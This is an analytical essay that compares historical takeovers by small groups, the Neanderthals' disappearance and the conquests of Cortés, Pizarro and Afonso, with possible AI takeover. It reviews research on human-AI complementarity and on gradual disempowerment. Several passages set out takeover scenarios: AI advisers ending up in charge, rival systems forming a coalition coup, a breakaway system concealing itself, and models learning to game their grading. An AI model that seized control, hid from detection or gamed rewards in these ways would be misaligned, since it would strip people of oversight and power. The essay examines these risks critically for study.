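Late Neanderthals were vulnerable. *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* finds that those across Europe were genetically very similar, and that most descended from a single expansion that began about 65,000 years ago. They may have been absorbed through interbreeding rather than dying out in the usual sense. Amadei, Lin and Fattorini (2025), in *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*, calculate that small groups of immigrants could have replaced nearly all their genes this way in 10,000 to 30,000 years, even if neither side had any advantage.

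Other simulations disagree about the role of competition. Institute for Basic Science's *Supercomputer model simulations reveal cause of Neanderthal extinction* reports that only competition could explain so fast a decline. A newer study described by SciTechDaily found that neither climate nor competition was enough alone, and that stronger links between groups may have helped modern humans survive. Because these models can produce the extinction from different causes, a model that does so is only weak evidence for the cause it assumes. The work of Gilpin's team shows that a cultural lead can be decisive between equally intelligent groups, but it doesn't show that such a lead caused the Neanderthals' extinction.

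### The conquistadors

The Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the sixteenth century are much better documented. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) uses three of them to argue that a small force can defeat a vastly larger one without an overwhelming lead in technology.

| | Hernán Cortés | Francisco Pizarro | Afonso de Albuquerque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Aztec empire | Inca empire | Ports around the Indian Ocean |
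| European soldiers | About 500 at first, 1,000 at the end | 168 at first | Usually about 1,000 |
| Time taken | Two years | Forty years to full control | Seven years |
| Epidemic | Began during the war | Under way on arrival | Played no part |

Steel armour, horses and guns were new to the Aztecs and Incas, but the Spaniards had few of them and could still be killed. Afonso's opponents sometimes had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment could have taken Mexico. He thinks the Europeans were also better at strategy and diplomacy, because they had practised. The Portuguese had been seizing African ports for a century, and Pizarro could learn from Cortés's example. Pizarro invited himself to a meeting with the Inca emperor, took him hostage, and ruled through him for months.

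Readers objected that disease was the main cause. It clearly mattered in Peru, where an epidemic helped bring on the civil war that Pizarro exploited. In Mexico, smallpox came after Cortés had seized the Aztec emperor and fled the capital, and it killed his allies as well as his enemies. Kokotajlo argues that even an empire that lost 90 per cent of its people would have outnumbered the invaders many times over. His critics answered that such an empire is much weaker than a healthy one a tenth of the size, because its chain of command has collapsed. This is a good point, but it doesn't apply to Afonso, who won without help from an epidemic.

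The Spaniards' local allies are a bigger problem for the comparison. In the final assault on the Aztec capital, about 1,000 Spaniards fought alongside 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors. Much of the war was a revolt by the Aztecs' neighbours, which Cortés helped to organize. The Spaniards later took control of the region by breaking their treaties with these allies. The conquest therefore shows how a small group can gain power through other people's conflicts, but it is poor evidence that 500 men can overpower millions.

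Kokotajlo draws a similar lesson for AI. He pictures humans fighting other humans who have AI advisers, rather than humans fighting robots, with the advisers in charge by the end. The AIs would not need new weapons if they were better at running drones, breaking into computers and persuading people.

Chance and selection could account for some of the pattern too. Kokotajlo replies that three such conquests from one small region in one period can hardly be luck, and that the conquistadors had few failures. He predicted from the first two cases that he would find a third, and only then discovered Afonso. But he was looking for successes, and some expeditions failed. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest Cortés, led some 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four of them reached Mexico. Kokotajlo acknowledges that he is not a historian, but in a later talk, *Lessons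 on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that he had since read more history and had not changed his overall view.

The targets of these conquests also knew almost nothing about the invaders. Governments today know how Cortés and Pizarro won, and many are already suspicious of AI. But AI systems are trained on the same histories, and people already use them at work and at home.

### One system, many copies or many rivals

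How large a lead must be to become decisive depends on who is competing. A single AI system that broke away from its developer would start with little computing power and no factories, so it would need either an enormous lead or a great deal of human help. If it revealed itself too early, people could use other AI systems to look for it.

Many copies of one model could already be working throughout the economy, with access to money and machines that people had given them. If training had given them all the same aim, they might cooperate without negotiating. But people who discovered how one copy behaved would learn a lot about all the others, and could withdraw them all at once.

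Rival systems from different developers might keep one another in check, as European powers often did. With several developers only weeks apart, this is the most reassuring feature of the present situation. Such a balance prevents any one developer or system from dominating the rest, but it does not by itself protect people. The conquistadors fought one another throughout their conquests, and Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force twice the size of his own, but Spain still took Mexico. Kokotajlo thinks AI systems could likewise compete fiercely and still take control from humans. He describes this as a coup in which powerful systems decide that the time has come to form a coalition of their own.

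Christiano's views suggest that AI could be dangerous even without a sudden lead. He has long expected a fairly gradual takeoff, yet in November 2026 he told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He worries that training rewards AI systems for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. That problem could affect every developer's systems at once, even if no developer is far ahead.

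Vinding, by contrast, thinks the history of economic growth makes a sudden takeoff by one local AI unlikely. He warns that people who focus on a single all-important system may neglect wider cultural and institutional changes, though he does not offer this as a reason for complacency. His argument has less force against the possibility of many AI systems gaining influence together.

Kokotajlo now works on ways to slow the competition. Lawfare describes "AI 2040", a plan he wrote with many co-authors, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence by being extremely open with each other about AI research. If that openness extended to methods, it would also shorten any lead, because both sides could use discoveries that one might have kept secret.

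## Would humans share in what AI systems accumulate?

People might keep up with AI systems by learning what the systems discover or by using what they invent. The philosopher Neil Levy was optimistic about this in 2016, and also thought AI systems would have a reason to keep people thriving.

### Levy's argument

In *The Earthling's secret weapon*, Levy claims that intelligence achieves much less without culture than people assume. But he sees nothing to stop AI systems from acquiring culture, and they might then improve the process that produces it. They could change whom they copy and which innovations they accept, or test many variants of a practice in simulation and keep the best. He calls this a "cultural ratchet", in which better culture helps AI systems develop still better culture.

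Levy thinks people would remain useful because groups reason better when their members disagree. Suppose two scientists favour rival theories. Each looks mainly for evidence that supports their own theory, which is a poor way to test it. But each also looks hard for flaws in the other's theory, so together they test both. If everyone in a group favours the same theory, discussion may only make them more confident. Developers could try to build AI systems that aren't biased towards their own views, but Levy suspects that committed rivals sometimes find important truths that impartial reasoners would miss.

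AI systems could simulate human disagreement, but Levy thinks consulting real people may be more efficient. The systems would then have a reason to keep people alive, in good enough conditions to work on questions that interest them. People would also gain from the systems' discoveries, because innovations have often spread even between hostile groups. Since much of culture consists of tools and surroundings that help people think, Levy believes people might keep up without enhancing their brains.

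He doesn't think the argument is decisive. He concedes that AI systems might simulate diversity well enough, or that their innovations might do people more harm than good.

### How much is diversity worth?

The best-known support for the value of diversity is a mathematical model that Hong and Page (2004) presented in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They gave simulated problem solvers different ways of representing a problem and searching for solutions. The most able solvers tended to be alike and got stuck in the same places, so a more diverse group could outperform them. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* describes a later replication, which concluded that diversity may sometimes matter more than ability but that these models can't reliably show when.

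Among real teams, the average benefit of diversity is tiny. *The relationship between team diversity and team performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024) combined results from 615 reports and found average correlations below 0.1, which means that diversity accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation in performance. The correlations were more positive for complex or creative tasks.

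Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2023), in *The Effects of Group Composition and Dynamics on Collective Performance*, compared diversity with skill. They had 196 groups of three assign imaginary students to rooms, following rules such as keeping certain students apart. Average skill predicted a group's performance better than all the other factors combined, including how much the members' skills varied. If AI systems become far more skilled than people, this is a problem for Levy, because adding a person to a group of AI systems would lower its average skill.

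His argument is stronger for research. *The Diversity Gap*, a review of the evidence, finds that diversity helps most in complex, creative work, when people are choosing problems and forming hypotheses. AI agents did both poorly in the 2026 research experiments, so people may have something to contribute, at least until AI systems improve.

### Could AI systems supply their own diversity?

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so AI systems would have to get diversity from somewhere else. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested whether people are a better source than a second model. They put 3,957 questions, such as whether an agent's plan was dangerous, to AI models and to 416 people. Groups of three people chose the right answer 62.5 per cent of the time, compared with 65.3 per cent for Anthropic's Sonnet model. People's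 errors were less correlated with a model's (0.41) than Sonnet's were with those of Google's Gemini (0.60). Someone who always knew whether to trust the people or Sonnet would have scored 78 per cent.

This supports Levy's premise that people add variety, although the researchers deliberately chose tasks that models found difficult. However, nobody knew in advance whether to trust the human or the AI answers. Across 260 combinations of task, model and confidence measure, even the best rule tested for choosing between them scored 0.3 percentage points lower on average than always using the better source.

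AI assistance also made people's mistakes more like the AI's. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, people were right 36.7 per cent of the time without assistance, but only 20.6 per cent of the time when they could choose from answers that Sonnet suggested. If people come to rely on AI advice, they may lose the independence that would make them useful to AI systems.

Models from different developers provide some diversity even when no people are involved. *The Interaction Tax* (2026) reports that the errors of Claude, GPT and Gemini models were nearly unrelated on some tasks, but clearly related when the models had to find a short route through 100 points. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), teams that mixed model families agreed less often and behaved like slightly larger groups of independent agents.

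But mixing models can add weaker members to a team. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports that when small models debated, mixed teams did worse than the best single-model team in six of eight comparisons. On one set of arithmetic problems, a team of Qwen and Llama agents scored 33.7 per cent, while an all-Qwen team scored 58.8 per cent. Brinkmann and colleagues think machines could probably learn to maintain cultural diversity without people, for example by encouraging groups to follow different local customs.

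### Do people improve on AI alone?

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to gather results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI performed 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In studies that also tested AI alone, people with AI performed 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The same team's 2024 analysis, mostly of older kinds of AI, had found a gap of 0.23 standard deviations in the same direction. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that in the earlier data, human involvement often lowered performance when the AI was already better than the person.

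These averages include some successful combinations. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes a rating task in which an AI was right 87.7 per cent of the time and people 75.1 per cent. On the cases where the AI was least confident, however, its accuracy was only 60.5 per cent, while people's was 71.3 per cent. Sending just those cases to people produced better results than using the AI for everything. If those cases made up a fifth of the total, overall accuracy would rise by about two percentage points. Sending them to people would no longer help if the AI reached 72 per cent accuracy on them.

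Conversation may help more than choosing between answers. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed the answers of 667 people to questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. GPT-4o scored 71 per cent alone, and people working with it did better. People also improved on questions the AI couldn't answer by itself, especially if they were good at working out what information it had. But GPT-4o was an old model by 2026. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people using both a language model and standard planning software managed stock about 10 per cent better than either people or the model did using only the software.

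People can therefore still improve on AI in some tasks, but that alone doesn't give AI systems a reason to keep all of humanity flourishing. Human advice is slow and expensive compared with another run of a model, and a few thousand people might provide most of the useful variety. Similarly, plant breeders keep wild relatives of wheat because their genes may be useful, but a seed bank needs only a small sample. Levy's AI systems would have to let their human advisers think and argue freely, but they would not have to give them any power, just as a company can value a consultant's advice without giving them a vote.

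### Using what nobody understands

Levy's other reason for optimism is that innovations spread, which is consistent with Hanson's view. People can learn some of what AI systems discover, even when it looks strange at first, as professional Go players did from AlphaGo. In its match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that it estimated a human would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing.

People can also benefit from things they don't understand. Levy gives the example of food taboos, which often protect people who cannot explain why the taboos work. In Fiji, customs that forbid pregnant women to eat certain sea fish reduce their risk of poisoning. Similarly, a patient could take an AI-designed drug even if nobody knew why it worked, provided that trials had shown it to be safe.

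A computer-checked proof is a similar case in mathematics. Once Lean has verified every step, mathematicians can use the theorem in further work even if nobody can follow the argument. They still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it does. But they may not learn the idea behind the proof, which could have helped them solve a different problem.

Brinkmann and colleagues suggest that science could come to rely less on theory. People pass on theories partly because a theory compresses many observations into something a student can learn. Machines can store and use far more data than people can, so they have less need for that compression. AlphaFold, for example, can predict a protein's shape without providing a simple theory of how proteins fold. Scientists might then spend more time gathering data for the next model and less developing theories.

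In that case people would benefit from AI systems' knowledge without being able to extend it themselves. They would also depend on the systems to repair or adapt what those systems had made. People could safely use traditional techniques they didn't understand because earlier generations had tried them, and customs that did serious harm tended to disappear. A new AI-designed technique has no such history, and the system that designed it may have different goals from the people who use it.

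### Losing power gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose power without any AI system trying to seize it. In this account, economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because those institutions need human work. Governments depend on citizens for taxes, soldiers and administration, and companies need employees and customers. If AI systems can do the work better and more cheaply, companies that keep people in charge may lose business to those that don't. Governments funded by taxes from AI companies would have less reason to look after their citizens.

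The effects could reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing people could use the money to influence laws and public opinion, making the process harder to stop. Kulveit and colleagues therefore doubt that people could protect themselves just by noticing what was happening.

Disempowerment can be relative, in which people grow richer but lose influence, or absolute, in which people struggle to meet basic needs. Suppose people start with all the income in the economy, and the economy then grows by 30 per cent a year while their total income grows by 5 per cent. After 20 years, they would have about 2.7 times their original income, but only 1.4 per cent of all income in the economy. They would have shared in what AI systems accumulated but lost nearly all their economic power.

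Culture could change in a similar way. Ideologies that destroy their followers have usually died out with them, because ideas needed human minds to spread. AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology no matter how much it harmed people. They could also test messages much faster than people learn to resist them.

Young people might also learn less from one another. People tend to copy those they admire, but if AI systems did most scientific work, curious and stubborn scientists might no longer succeed enough for others to imitate them. An AI system would be a poor role model, because it has different needs and can do things that no person can. It is unclear how much this would weaken human culture, since people still admire chess champions who lose to computers.

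*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a critical reply, argues that people would keep their power as owners even if nobody needed their labour. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to the owners of capital, who are people. Those owners would also decide what culture to pay for. The reply also argues that people exploited by AI would visibly do badly, so others would copy those who were flourishing. This depends on people learning from those who succeed, a habit that AI might weaken.

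The reply considers it much more likely that a few owners and officials would gain extreme power than that everyone would lose power, unless AI systems were pursuing their own aims. It also argues that people could respond to problems as they appeared, with help from AI. However, most people own little capital, so the majority could still be powerless even if a small elite kept control.

Even AI advisers that faithfully represented each person might not solve the problem. In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of its authors said the main uncertainty was whether cooperation gets easier or harder as everyone becomes smarter. Several small states in an arms race might use AI diplomats to agree on a truce. But the diplomats might compete to make threats they couldn't withdraw, or the weaker states might fear that a complicated agreement would eventually leave them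 powerless.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment describe how each loss of influence leads to the next, but leave out how people might organize to resist by forming movements, changing laws or refusing to use AI. He expects serious social conflict, perhaps before AI can replace most workers, and thinks it could slow, reverse or redirect the process. The timing matters because people have more power to resist, for example by striking, while others still need their work.
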